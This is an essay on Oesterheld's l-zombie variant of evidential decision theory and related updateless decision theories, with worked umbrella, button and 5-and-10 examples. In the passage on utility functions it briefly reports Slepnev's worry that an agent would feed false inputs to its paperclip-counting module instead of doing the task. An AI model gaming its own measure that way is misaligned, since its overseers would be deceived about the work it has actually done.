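Fallenstein took l-zombies seriously enough to ask how they should feel. Oesterheld needed only a mind with no physical location, and he built a decision rule around it, which he called the l-zombie variant of EDT, or LZEDT. An agent that follows LZEDT goes through four steps:

1. List the world models and give each its prior probability.
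2. Add an l-zombie to every world model. The l-zombie receives exactly what the agent has observed and picks an action, but it has no physical effects.
3. Treat "I am the l-zombie" as certain.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected utility, given that the l-zombie takes it.

Oesterheld described this in a few sentences, without a formula or calculations. The formula and arithmetic here are a reconstruction, but the payoffs come from his button problems.

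The agent must add l-zombies to all of its world models. If it added them to only some, being the l-zombie would be evidence for those worlds, and the agent would again rule out worlds because it can't find itself in them. The l-zombie must also be causally separate from everything else, because otherwise adding it would turn each world into a different one.

The agent has to be certain that it is the l-zombie because any doubt would bring the bridge problem back. If it assigned only 50% probability to being the l-zombie, it would have to divide the other 50% among physical processes that might be it, which would require knowing which processes qualify.

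### What happens to the observation

The EDT formula doesn't specify where in a world the agent's action occurs. LZEDT takes the action to be the l-zombie's.

Let Z(o) be the action that the l-zombie takes when it receives the observation o. The two rules are then:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(w | **o**, a) · U(w)

LZEDT: EU(a) = Σ P(w | Z(o) = a) · U(w)

The second formula omits the bold term that let the agent rule out worlds. In LZEDT, o appears only inside Z(o), where it identifies which of the l-zombie's possible decisions the agent is now making. Similarly, typing "6 + 9" into a calculator specifies which sum to do without giving any information about the world.

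The agent can condition on "the l-zombie receives o" without changing any of its probabilities, so it doesn't have to refuse to update. Updating multiplies each world's prior by the probability of the observation in that world, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The l-zombie receives o in every world by construction, so the agent multiplies every prior by 1. In the earlier example with five worlds, an agent that follows LZEDT leaves the probability of each world at 1/5.

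LZEDT therefore reaches the updateless procedure indirectly, by having the agent reason from a fictional position in which its data are equally likely in every world.

### How the choice reaches the real world

Under EDT, an action is judged only by how good the news of it would be, so we can ask what would be best for the l-zombie to do even though it can't press a button or pick up an umbrella.

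Suppose you type 6 + 9 into a calculator and it displays 15. You now know what a calculator of the same model in another city would display for the same sum, although no signal has passed between them. The l-zombie is related to a physical agent in the same way. If both apply the same reasoning to the same observation, learning that the l-zombie takes an action is conclusive evidence that the physical agent takes it too. Worlds in which the physical agent does something else get probability zero, and the agent can compare the worlds that remain under each action.

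*SUDT* relies on the same link in the problem with a million people in separate rooms. Fallenstein needed Omega's coin to put you in the position of an l-zombie, but Oesterheld puts the agent in that position for every decision, including whether to carry an umbrella.

The agent therefore needs to know how likely each physical process is to behave one way or another, given what the l-zombie does. It doesn't need to know whether it is one of those processes. When the correlation is perfect, as in the examples below, a process does whatever the l-zombie does.

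### Rain and a sensor

A small example shows why an agent whose probabilities never respond to its observations would still react to a fire alarm.

The prior probability of rain is 0.3. A sensor reads "rain" with probability 0.9 if it will rain and 0.2 if it will be sunny. Taking an umbrella is worth +5 in rain and −1 in sun, compared with leaving it at home. The weather and the reading can combine in four ways.

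| Weather | Physical sensor reads | Prior probability | Gain from taking the umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | "rain" | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | +5 |
| Sun | "rain" | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | −1 |
| Rain | "sun" | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | +5 |
| Sun | "sun" | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | −1 |

Suppose the agent sees the reading "rain". If it follows ordinary EDT, it discards both rows in which the sensor reads "sun". The probabilities of the remaining rows add up to 0.41, so the probability of rain rises to 0.27 ÷ 0.41, or about 0.66. Taking the umbrella is then better than leaving it by 0.66 × 5 − 0.34 × 1 ≈ 2.95.

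Under LZEDT the agent keeps all four rows. The l-zombie has received "rain" in every one of them, including those in which the physical sensor reads "sun". If the l-zombie takes the umbrella, so does the physical agent in the rows where it has received the same reading. In the other rows the physical agent is responding to "sun", and the l-zombie's response to "rain" gives no information about what it does. Those rows contribute the same amount whether the l-zombie takes the umbrella or not, so they cancel out of the comparison. The advantage of taking the umbrella is

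0.27 × 5 + 0.14 × (−1) = 1.21.

This is the updated advantage multiplied by the 0.41 chance of getting the reading (2.95 × 0.41 = 1.21), so both agents take the umbrella.

If the reading is "sun", the same calculation gives 0.03 × 5 + 0.56 × (−1) = −0.41, so the agent leaves the umbrella at home. (The match with the earlier 0.41 is a coincidence.) An agent that updated would get −0.41 ÷ 0.59, or about −0.7, and would also leave it at home. With no sensor, taking the umbrella would be worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8, so the agent would carry it every day. The sensor therefore changes what the agent does, even though the agent's probability of rain stays at 0.3 throughout.

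The sensor's accuracy affects the calculation through the correlation. A physical agent receives the reading "rain" in 90% of the rainy cases and only 20% of the sunny ones, so the l-zombie's response to "rain" affects a much larger share of the rainy cases than of the sunny ones. The agent omits only one part of updating, the division by 0.41, which is the overall probability of a "rain" reading. Dividing every action's value by the same positive number can't change which is highest.

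More generally, the values under the two rules are related by

EU under LZEDT = P(o) × (EU under EDT) + C,

where C is the same for every action. This holds if at most one physical agent in each world receives o, that agent does what the l-zombie does, and the l-zombie's response to o carries no news about anything in the worlds where no physical agent receives o. Under those conditions an agent that follows LZEDT makes the same choices as one that updates in the ordinary way.

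Wei Dai had already made this point about his updateless theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), using an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, a program states the probability that the ball will be red. It scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn, and it aims to maximise its average score over all possible orders of the balls.

Suppose the first ball is red. If we count the balls as distinct, there are 3,628,800 possible orders, and half of them begin with a white ball. In those, the program never makes a prediction after seeing a red ball first, so that prediction can't affect its score. In the other 1,814,400 orders, the second ball is red 4/9 of the time. Predicting 4/9 therefore gives the best average score over all the orders, and updating would give the same number. In Dai's sample run, the first ball is red and the program's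 next prediction is 0.444.

Dai pointed out that the program could even find approximately correct predictions by brute force. It would generate random rules for turning a history of draws into a prediction, work out the average score of each, and keep the best. It would never have to set a probability to zero or rescale the rest.

### When one response gives away another

The calculation in the umbrella example depends on the assumption that the agent's response to one reading gives no information about its response to the other.

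An agent could have a habit of either always taking its umbrella or never taking it. If its sensor reads "sun" and the l-zombie takes the umbrella anyway, that is now evidence about all four rows of the table, because a physical agent that reads "rain" will take the umbrella too. The advantage of taking it is −0.41 + 1.21 = 0.8, so the agent takes the umbrella on "sun". By the same calculation it takes the umbrella on "rain", so the sensor is useless to it.

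A weaker link can cause the same problem. Let c be the amount by which taking the umbrella on "sun" raises the probability that a physical agent takes it on "rain". Taking the umbrella on "sun" is then worth −0.41 + 1.21c, which is positive when c is greater than about 0.34. An agent that follows ordinary EDT avoids the problem in this example because, when it reads "sun", it discards the worlds where the sensor reads "rain" before it chooses.

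An agent that works out its response afresh from each reading, and knows its own goals and habits, seems to have little to learn about one response from the other. But both responses come from the same program, so if the agent isn't sure how that program works, it could well learn something about what it does with "rain" by finding out what it does with "sun".

One way to avoid the assumption is to choose both responses at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, set out two versions of Dai's theory in formal terms. In the original version, an agent picks the best output for the input it has just received. In the improved version, it picks the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs before looking at any input, and afterwards just looks up the answer. There are four such mappings in the umbrella example:

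| Policy | Expected gain over never taking the umbrella |
|---|---|
| Take it only on "rain" | 1.21 |
| Always take it | 0.80 |
| Never take it | 0 |
| Take it only on "sun" | −0.41 |

An agent that compares whole policies follows the sensor no matter how its responses to different readings are correlated. Oesterheld said in reply to a comment from Dai that LZEDT doesn't explicitly optimize policies, so an agent that follows it does need the assumption.

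Like LZEDT, agents that update can have trouble when agents' responses to different observations are linked. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) discusses agents that use EDT and update only by ruling out worlds where nobody makes their observation. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved in 2024 that such an agent's choices also look best from the prior's standpoint. According to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, the proof assumes that other agents act as you do if and only if they know exactly what you know, and that you care as much about their payoffs as about your own. In 2017, Conitzer had described a case in which agents with different information plausibly act alike anyway. In that case, an agent of this kind can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money overall.

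### The two buttons again

Ordinary EDT needed a bridge in only one of Oesterheld's two button problems. In both problems, the two agents are similar, and pressing the button creates 1 unit of utility in one room and −50 in the other.

In One Button Per Agent, with perfect correlation, both agents do whatever the l-zombie does. Pressing is therefore worth −49, as under ordinary EDT, so the agent doesn't press.

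In One Button Per World, where the rooms are in two equally probable worlds, the l-zombie is in both. If it presses, the physical agent presses in whichever world is actual, so pressing is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−50) = −24.5.

Refraining is worth 0, so again the agent doesn't press. Under ordinary EDT, pressing is worth −24.5 only if the agent in world 2 counts as you, and +1 otherwise.

Oesterheld states in each problem that one of the agents is an instantiation of you. The LZEDT calculations don't use this information, and they don't depend on whether the other agent is one too. It is enough to know that both agents do what the l-zombie does.

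The general relation between the two rules may not hold in One Button Per World. Suppose the agent in world 2 doesn't count as you. Under ordinary EDT, you rule out world 2 because nobody there is making your observation. But the agent there still presses if the l-zombie presses, so what happens in world 2 depends on the l-zombie's choice, and world 2 counts in full under LZEDT.

### Worlds with nobody in them

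LZEDT gives a lot of probability to worlds that an ordinary agent would rule out at once. For example, a world containing only rocks keeps its entire prior. One might worry that such worlds would dominate the calculation, especially if most possible worlds are like this.

In the five-world example, only worlds 4 and 5 contain an agent that observes o. The agent takes a₁ in world 4 and a₂ in world 5. Suppose the l-zombie's action matches the agent's perfectly in both worlds, and that the l-zombie is equally likely to take either action in the other three. The total probability that the l-zombie takes a₁ is then 1/2, with 1/5 from world 4, 0 from world 5 and 1/10 from each of the others. Dividing each world's contribution by 1/2 gives the probability of that world given a₁, and the same method gives the probabilities given a₂.

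| World | Probability given a₁ | Probability given a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1/5 each | 1/5 each |
| 4 | 2/5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2/5 |

The first three worlds have the same probability in both columns, so they add the same amount to the value of each action, however good or bad they are. The difference between the actions is therefore 2/5 × (U(w₄) − U(w₅)), where 2/5 is the prior probability that some physical agent observes o. Under ordinary EDT the difference is U(w₄) − U(w₅), so the preferred action is the same. If 99.9% of the prior went to worlds without agents, the difference would be a thousandth of the EDT difference but would have the same sign.

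For this to work, the l-zombie's action must not be evidence about whether the world contains agents. Suppose we kept the five priors but gave the l-zombie a 90% chance of taking a₁ in the first three worlds. The probability of being in one of those worlds would then be 0.54 ÷ 0.74, or about 73%, given a₁, and only 0.06 ÷ 0.26, or about 23%, given a₂. An agent that disliked lifeless worlds might take a₂ merely because it is evidence against being in one.

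But if the agent is 90% confident that its reasoning leads to a₁, it should be equally confident whether or not a physical agent carries out the reasoning. World 4 should then have nine times the prior of world 5, for example 0.36 against 0.04. With those priors, the first three worlds have a combined probability of 60% given either action, so they again don't affect the comparison.

Oesterheld wrote that an agent following LZEDT "cannot significantly influence" worlds without agents and so doesn't optimize for them. The agent also doesn't need to determine whether a rock is running its program. If the rock warms in the sun at the same rate whatever the l-zombie does, it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

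## In what sense is the logical zombie a fiction?

An agent that follows LZEDT chooses as if it were certainly a mind without a body, although it normally has every reason to think it has one. Oesterheld calls the l-zombie a fiction used for practical reasons. He says LZEDT doesn't imply that l-zombies exist or that you are secretly one, and doesn't rest on an exotic ethical view about the moral weight of worlds that aren't actual.

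### What the rule does without

In the LZEDT formula, the l-zombie appears only in Z(o), its response to the observation o. We can replace "the l-zombie takes a" with "the agent's program outputs a given o" without changing any of the numbers. The formula therefore doesn't need the l-zombie, as long as a program has a definite output for each input whether or not anything runs it. An agent can be unsure what that output is and assign probabilities to the possibilities without believing that something is computing it somewhere.

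L-zombies that really existed would interfere with the agent's decision. Suppose there were one in every world, and carrying an umbrella reduced its utility by 2 units. In the earlier example, the advantage of taking the umbrella on a "rain" reading would fall from 1.21 to −0.79, and the physical agent would get wet to spare the l-zombie. Oesterheld's l-zombie adds nothing to the sum because it is fictional.

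The probability you assign to being an l-zombie also doesn't matter, since it isn't in the formula. You could hardly be one in Fallenstein's sense while following the rule, because nobody ever runs an l-zombie's program, and a physical agent runs its own program when it makes a decision. Oesterheld adds his l-zombie even to worlds where the agent is alive, so he uses Fallenstein's term fairly loosely.

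The denial about moral weight is harder to accept. In One Button Per World, if the agent in world 2 doesn't count as you, an ordinary agent rules out world 2 and presses the button. An agent that follows LZEDT refrains because of the loss of 50 in world 2, which looks like concern for people who don't exist. A reader asked Oesterheld whether world 2 might still exist without the agent in it. He answered that only one of the two worlds exists, so concern for real people elsewhere can't explain why the agent refrains.

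A homeowner who buys fire insurance also spends money because of a world that may never be actual. She does so because she thinks a real fire might happen, not because she cares about merely possible ones. An agent that follows LZEDT likewise gives world 2 a probability of 1/2, but it has set some of its information aside, while the homeowner really doesn't know whether there will be a fire. Someone who was sure of world 1 but cared equally about what happens in both worlds would also refrain. Each world's utility is multiplied by a weight, and we can't tell from the choice whether that weight is a probability or a degree of concern. The ethical view would therefore be enough to justify refraining, but an agent can follow LZEDT without holding it.

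*Suffering of the nonexistent* argues that we should extend our moral sympathy to beings outside what we usually call existence. Anyone who agrees would have a reason of their own not to press the button, but they might also have to consider the l-zombie's welfare, which LZEDT ignores.

### Acting on a known falsehood

It can be rational to treat a premise as certain even though you believe it is false. People often do this when the premise gives the right answers. Navigators who steer by the stars calculate as if the stars were fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth. They know there is no sphere, but the calculation gives the right angles.

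Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, calls the attitude that guides action in such cases "acceptance". He argues that you may accept things you don't believe, and that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context that you wouldn't accept in another. He also distinguishes acceptance from mere pretence. An actor who shouts "Fire!" on stage doesn't then leave the theatre, whereas an agent that follows LZEDT acts on its premise, so "accepts" may describe it better than Oesterheld's "pretends". But the agent uses the same premise for every decision, so it could drop the premise only in contexts where it isn't deciding anything.

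Acting on a false certainty is usually dangerous because other people can bet against you. Suppose a stranger offers you $1 if you have no body, but you must pay him $1,000 if you do. Someone who believed they were an l-zombie would take the bet. Under LZEDT, if the l-zombie accepts, so does the physical agent in every world where one receives the offer, and each of those agents loses $1,000. If p is the prior probability that a physical agent receives the offer, and utility is just money, accepting is worth −1,000p, so the agent refuses. Its false premise specifies only where in the model it makes its choice, and it still calculates the consequences from the physical worlds.

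The premise can make the agent do worse when it leads the agent to ignore the fact that nobody in some world makes the agent's observation. In One Button Per World, if the agent in world 2 isn't you, you lose 1 unit by not pressing. The navigators' defence fails here, because the fiction gives a different answer from the one you would reach using everything you know. Oesterheld's defence is that there may be no fact about whether the agent in world 2 is you. If there is no such fact, ordinary EDT had no correct answer for the fiction to replace with a wrong one. His defence doesn't cover the case where there is such a fact and you know it.

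### A separate picture of the world

An agent that follows LZEDT can also have ordinary beliefs. After its sensor reads "rain", it can believe that the chance of rain is 0.66 and still use the prior of 0.3 to choose. *Addressing the Free Will Problem by Reconciling Different Perspectives* describes a similar division in people who think that only one future is possible but treat several as open when they decide. Their position is easier, though, because they don't know which future will happen.

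Fallenstein thought that you would always choose correctly without updating, so you don't strictly need an updated picture of the world. Fallenstein still wanted one, "not for instrumental reasons, but because I want one." On this view, a well-designed AI would make choices using something close to updateless decision theory. It would use updated probabilities in many of its intermediate calculations, but "I compute, therefore I am" would have no fundamental role.

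The beliefs and the choices are more closely connected than this suggests, because telling someone what you believe is itself an action. Suppose somebody asks the agent with the "rain" reading for the probability of rain, and scores its answer by the logarithmic rule from Dai's urn. The agent picks the answer x that maximises

0.27 × log x + 0.14 × log(1 − x).

The best answer is the updated probability, 0.27 ÷ 0.41, or about 0.66. If asked whether it is an l-zombie and rewarded for telling the truth, the agent will say no. A physical agent answers only in worlds where it has a body, so "no" is correct whenever anyone actually says it.

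In One Button Per World, the agents in both worlds would respond alike if asked how likely world 1 is, so the best answer is 50%. But if the agent in world 2 isn't you, you should assign world 1 a probability of 1 after updating. You therefore can't update without deciding whether she is you. Anyone who wants a picture of the world for its own sake, as Fallenstein did, still needs a bridge, even if they can make decisions without one.

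### Views that take the l-zombie literally

Fallenstein had several reasons for thinking that every possible human mind probably exists physically, in which case there are no l-zombies. Space may be infinite. The rapid expansion of the early universe may have produced other universes, and in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, reality has many branches. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure exists.

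None of this prevents an agent from pretending to be an l-zombie, so the LZEDT rule doesn't change. The point matters more to ordinary EDT. Suppose world 2 is so vast that it also contains somebody who is undoubtedly you, far from the button that destroys 50 units, in an identical room with a button that does nothing. Your observations then no longer rule out world 2. If you update only by ruling worlds out, pressing is worth −24.5, as it is under LZEDT, whether or not the agent at the destructive button counts as you. In a large enough universe, the two theories would disagree less often.

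One reader of Fallenstein's essay thought l-zombies were impossible in a stronger sense, because the concept was incoherent: no observation could distinguish an l-zombie from a normal person. When someone asked for arguments, this reader answered, "you're already an l-zombie". The other person replied that an l-zombie *would* act like a normal person if it existed, but it doesn't exist, so it doesn't act at all. This reply seems right. Even if it weren't, LZEDT's calculation could still work, because it doesn't use the supposedly incoherent part of the story, which is whether the l-zombie is conscious.

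It would be much worse for LZEDT if a program had no definite answer until somebody ran it. Z(o) would then have no value in worlds where no physical agent observes o, and the agent couldn't condition on it there. Leaving those worlds out wouldn't help, because the agent would have to solve the bridge problem to know which worlds they are.

Scott Garrabrant also thinks that l-zombies make no sense, but his reason is that existence adds nothing to a computation. He explained this in 2014 with a dialogue about creatures that evolve in a cellular automaton. One speaker hopes that the creatures will survive, and keeps hoping after she hears that the simulation has been cancelled. She would prefer a world with simple rules to contain life even if nobody had ever run it, because she cares about what the rules would lead to. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended a similar view in his reply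 to Fallenstein. He argued that if some special ingredient made our world real, the people in a world without it would have exactly the same evidence for it as we do.

If no world is more real than any other, it makes little sense to ask about the probability that a world is actual. Garrabrant replaces that probability with a degree of caring, and he cares more about worlds with simple laws. If his weights are the same as the agent's prior, every LZEDT calculation gives the same result. Only the agent's description of the calculation would change, since the l-zombie would be as real as anyone else and other worlds would really have moral weight.

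A critic in the discussion thought it made little sense to care less about people because they "run on uglier physics". Wei Dai suggested a way to care about everyone equally and still favour simple worlds. In his proposal, a universal computer receives every possible infinite string of 0s and 1s, and each string counts equally. A world that takes 10 digits to specify comes from one string in 1,024, while a world that takes 20 digits comes from about one in a million. Simple worlds get more weight because there are more copies of them.

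Brian Tomasik explores the same idea in *Why does physics exist*, an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. Oesterheld recommends it to readers interested in the literal claims. Tomasik gives a 47.5% probability that the question in his title is too confused to mean anything, but he describes giving up on existence altogether as "a bridge I'm not yet ready to cross." In an appendix he works out what giving up on it would involve. One of his examples is the Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by chance from drifting matter, with false memories. Tomasik suggests that we simply not act like Boltzmann brains, rather than try to show that we probably aren't them, as we normally would. His reason is that the copies of us that aren't Boltzmann brains can do far more good. As in LZEDT, a policy about how to act replaces a belief about where one is.

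Tomasik accepts simplicity as a guide to belief but finds it "morally ghastly" as a guide to concern, because a world whose program is one digit longer would matter only half as much. His own impulse is that all universes should matter equally, if anyone can make sense of that. The choice of weights can change what an agent does under LZEDT. Suppose that world 2 in the button problem takes six more digits to specify than world 1. If the agent weights worlds by simplicity, world 2 gets 1/64 of the weight of world 1. The value of pressing is then 1 − 50/64, or about 0.22, so the agent should press. If both worlds matter equally, the value is 1 − 50 = −49, and the agent shouldn't press.

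Fallenstein thought Garrabrant was probably right, but wanted to hedge. Fallenstein suggested acting as if existence makes a difference until something happens as bizarre as everyone on Earth suddenly hearing a voice announce that all mathematically possible worlds are equally real. If existence does matter, ignoring it could be a terrible mistake, and if it doesn't, the caution does little harm. An agent that follows LZEDT acts on a hypothesis that seems false to it, whereas Fallenstein's hypothesis only seemed unlikely.

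The physicist Markus Müller comes closest to making the l-zombie literal. *Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller 2026) starts from an agent's "self state", an abstract pattern that contains everything there is to say about the agent at one moment. The agent is the pattern itself, rather than one of its physical copies that doesn't know which copy it is. The copies are just places where the pattern occurs. The chance of each possible next state is what a universal method of learning from regularities would predict from the present state. In Müller's simplest model, a self state is a string of 0s and 1s that grows by one digit at a time. After n ones in a row, the chance that the next digit is a zero is roughly 1/n for most values of n, so patterns tend to continue. Müller has proved for this model that an agent will typically seem to live in an external world with simple laws.

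If Müller is right, "I am an abstract mind with no location" is literally true. His theory doesn't compete with LZEDT, however, because it concerns what an agent should expect to experience next, and its postulates don't cover choices. It also bases every prediction on the agent's present state, whereas LZEDT uses the agent's observation only to identify which decision the agent is making.

Accepting Müller's theory would still affect what an agent puts into the LZEDT formula. The agent needs models of a physical world that it shares with others, and Müller regards such a world as an approximation. The approximation is excellent in everyday life, so the agent would still take its umbrella. But Müller's theory implies that shutting down a computer simulation of people doesn't generally end their lives, so an agent that believed him would have much less reason to pay to keep one running.

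## Does the pretence solve the bridge problem or only move it?

In the umbrella example, the physical agent did whatever the l-zombie did when both received the same reading. An agent that follows LZEDT can't find this in a world model, which doesn't label anything as an agent. It has to work out how the particles in the model are likely to behave given each action the l-zombie might take. Oesterheld wrote that LZEDT reasons about the real world through such correlations, but he didn't explain how the agent finds them. If it needs a bridge to do so, pretending to be an l-zombie doesn't avoid the bridge problem.

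### Finding the hardware by proof

In a discussion of Bensinger's problem, Vladimir Slepnev, who helped develop Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), described a way to do without a bridge. A UDT agent knows its own source code and has a world program that computes everything that happens. It tries to prove theorems of the form "if my program turns these inputs into these outputs, the world program behaves in this way". It then picks the outputs that lead to the best result.

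Suppose the world program is a cellular automaton, and one corner of the grid contains a computer that runs the agent's program and is wired to a button. The agent knows the grid's rules and starting state, but nothing in them marks the computer. The agent can still identify it in the course of proving "if my program outputs 'press', the button goes down". It might show that a certain pattern of cells corresponds to the first step of its program, and that the rules always turn a pattern for one step into a pattern for the next. The last pattern must therefore correspond to the program's output, and the rest of the proof follows the signal down the wire to the button.

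Matching patterns to program steps is only a lemma in a proof here, although it looks like a bridge. The agent doesn't have to assign the matching a probability or decide whether it is the one correct matching, because any matching that yields a valid proof will do. Putnam's rock isn't a problem either, since it warms the same way whatever the program outputs.

LZEDT could use the same method, because the l-zombie's action is the output of the agent's program. Such a proof gives a perfect correlation between the l-zombie and the button.

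The agent still has to know exactly which program it is, even if it doesn't know where that program runs. One reader objected that people have no exact description of themselves, yet can recognize themselves in a model if someone points to roughly the right part of it. Slepnev agreed that an agent that could do this would be good to have, but said nobody knew how to do it mathematically. Proofs about a world described particle by particle would also be far too long for any real machine to find. Slepnev's account shows that an agent can do without a bridge rule in principle, but real agents would have to estimate most of their correlations.

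### What the agent is allowed to care about

Slepnev pointed out that his method requires the agent's utility function to apply to the basic description of the world, but we don't know how to write most of the things we care about in those terms. If we want an agent to make paperclips, for example, we have to tell it which arrangements of cells or quantum fields are paperclips, but we only know how paperclips look and feel to us.

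A reader suggested giving the agent a module that recognizes and counts paperclips, and defining utility by the module's count, with huge penalties for any world in which something has altered the module. Slepnev replied that this would require a mathematical model of how agents get their perceptions. The model would have to answer awkward questions, such as what you should expect to see if someone copies your perception module only when you win the lottery. He also feared that the agent would feed false inputs to the module instead of making paperclips. He and Vladimir Nesov had spent some time looking, without success, for a version of UDT whose utility depends on perceptions.

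Another reader proposed writing the preferences in ordinary language and adding a function that translates each term into each world model. Given the word "me", the function would return a configuration of billiard balls in a Newtonian model and a region of the wavefunction in a quantum one. This function would itself be a bridge, and Slepnev answered that defining it was the big problem.

LZEDT has the same difficulty, though Oesterheld's examples don't show it, because their payoffs are already in units of utility that both agents share. Suppose instead that the button in world 1 pays $1 to the person who presses it, the button in world 2 takes $50 from the person who presses it, and you care only about your own money. Let b be your credence that the person in world 2 counts as you, and suppose that both people do whatever the l-zombie does. Pressing is then worth

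0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × b × (−50),

so you should press only if b is below 2%. This is the same threshold as under ordinary EDT. LZEDT spares you the question "is that me?" when you work out the probabilities, but if you are selfish, you have to answer it anyway to work out the utilities.

### A matter of degree

For an agent whose utility doesn't depend on who it is, LZEDT changes the question. Oesterheld says only that the two agents in One Button Per World are "similar". Let q be the amount by which the l-zombie's pressing raises the probability that agent 2 presses. If agent 1 always does what the l-zombie does, and the l-zombie's choice is no evidence about which world is actual, the value of pressing compared with not pressing is

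0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 × q = 0.5 − 25q.

An agent that follows LZEDT should therefore press only if q is below 0.02.

| Who is in world 2 | q | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who runs your program | 1 | −24.5 |
| Someone who makes the same choice as you 60% of the time, whatever you choose | 0.2 | −4.5 |
| Someone who makes the same choice as you 51% of the time, whatever you choose | 0.02 | 0 |
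| Someone who tosses a coin | 0 | +0.5 |

In *Naturalized induction*, Oesterheld wrote that an agent following LZEDT "never pushes the button" in this problem, even if the second world very obviously contains no implementation of LZEDT. His claim depends on the similarity that the problem stipulates. He is right if agent 2 follows some other theory that usually gives the same answers, since q can be high even if the two programs share no code. But if agent 2 tosses a coin, or always presses out of habit, her behaviour doesn't depend on the l-zombie's choice, and the agent should press.

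The threshold for q is the same as the threshold for b, and the choice is just as sensitive to q as it was to b. But q concerns how agent 2 behaves, which is an improvement because one can investigate that. The model of world 2 is complete, so the agent could in principle give agent 2 other problems and compare her answers with its own. It would need about 2,500 comparable decisions to estimate their rate of agreement with a standard error of one percentage point.

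Someone would still have to judge which decisions are comparable. The rate of agreement can also mislead, because two people who nearly always refuse to press buttons will agree nearly all the time, even if neither's choice is evidence about the other's. To find q, the agent has to compare what agent 2 does when the l-zombie presses with what she does when it doesn't, but an agent that never presses has no cases of the first kind.

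The value of q also depends on what the agent has calculated, not just on world 2. If both programs are deterministic, each has one definite output, and q is uncertain only because the agent hasn't worked them out. Suppose it runs agent 2's program before choosing and finds that she refrains. The l-zombie's choice is then no further evidence about what she does, so q drops to zero and the agent presses. Oesterheld told Dai that LZEDT "isn't logically updateless", meaning that it sets aside the agent's observations but not the mathematical facts the agent has learned. The agent's choice can therefore depend on how much it calculates before deciding.

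### Sorting lists and mapping into fictions

Oesterheld rejected correlation as a test of whether a process is you because different processes can return the same output, as merge sort and insertion sort do. This is a good objection to a bridge, which is supposed to identify whose experiences you are having, but it has much less force under LZEDT. If the l-zombie runs merge sort and a physical machine runs insertion sort, the agent can prove that their outputs always match. It can then treat the machine's output as depending on its own choice without believing that it might be the machine.

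Matching outputs are enough only if nothing else about the machine matters. To sort a million items, merge sort makes about 20 million comparisons, while insertion sort makes about 250 billion on average. If the machine's running time or electricity bill affects utility, the agent needs to know which method the machine uses. An agent that cares what it is like to be the machine also needs to know this.

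Oesterheld was unsure about the device. He wrote that in a way it is "just a very wrong approach" to building bridges, because it maps the agent's algorithm "into fictions" rather than onto its real instantiations. He wondered whether it would be more reasonable to keep ordinary EDT and treat anything that could potentially be you as you. In One Button Per World, this generous bridge would usually count agent 2, so pressing would be worth −24.5, as under LZEDT with perfect correlation. But the agent would need to know what could potentially be it, and the arguments about rocks show how hard it is to limit what counts. The two approaches would also differ in a world where nobody resembles you but a psychologist has written down a prediction of your choice. The note would matter under LZEDT because it depends on what you would do, but the generous bridge would exclude it because nobody would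 say that you might be the note.

Oesterheld also told Dai that LZEDT seems easy to specify formally, "assuming a solution to naturalized induction". That is an odd condition for a theory meant to avoid part of naturalized induction. He may have meant that the agent still needs a prior over physical worlds. But it also needs P(w | Z(o) = a), the probability of each world given what the l-zombie does, and defining that probability involves all the difficulty of relating a program to matter. Oesterheld observed in the same reply that UDT seems to leave this problem to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module"; LZEDT needs such a module too.

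The pretence removes the question of whether a given physical process is the agent, which may have no answer. The agent must still estimate how each process depends on the output of the agent's program. That question is hard, but it makes sense even if Oesterheld is right about bridges.

### Five dollars or ten

LZEDT relies on statements about what follows if the agent's program outputs one thing or another. A program has only one output for a given input, so all but one of these statements start from a mathematically impossible supposition. Such suppositions, which Soares and Fallenstein call counterpossibles, cause problems even in very simple choices.

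An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It should take the $10. But suppose it chooses by searching for proofs about itself, as in Slepnev's account. Let S be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

1. Suppose S has a proof and the agent finds it. It then takes the $5, because $5 is better than nothing.
2. The first half of S is true, because taking the $5 gives $5. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
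3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's own proof system can reproduce this argument.
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that if such a system can prove "if S has a proof, S is true", it can prove S.

The agent can therefore find a valid proof of S. If it finds this proof before any proof that favours the $10, it takes the $5. *Embedded Agency* stresses that the agent can't correct the mistake by thinking or learning more. Fallenstein first noticed this problem in UDT, and Slepnev then gave an example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier can give it a valid proof that the worse action is best.

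In a discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a reader objected that people take the $10 without difficulty. Demski replied that you might well have absurd beliefs about what would happen if you took the $5, for example that you would have to be blind. These beliefs do no harm because you take the $10. They cause trouble if an agent expects to take the $5 and has absurd beliefs about what would happen if it took the $10.

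Using probabilities doesn't remove the problem. Calculating the probability of a world given an action requires dividing by the probability of the action, which is zero if the agent can prove that it won't take the action. The l-zombie doesn't help, because it runs the same program as the agent, so a proof about one is also a proof about the other. Oesterheld acknowledged that LZEDT inherits the 5-and-10 problem from EDT.

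Soares and Fallenstein object to keeping every action's probability slightly above zero, because the agent will then think about the wrong causes of the action. They imagine an agent so sure of taking the worse option that it would see taking the better one as a sign that cosmic rays had damaged its hardware, and would then pay a large sum to have itself reset. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.001 to taking the $10, nine-tenths of which comes from cosmic rays, and a reset costs $8. The agent then values taking the $10 at 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $10 = $2.80, so it takes the $5, as it expected.

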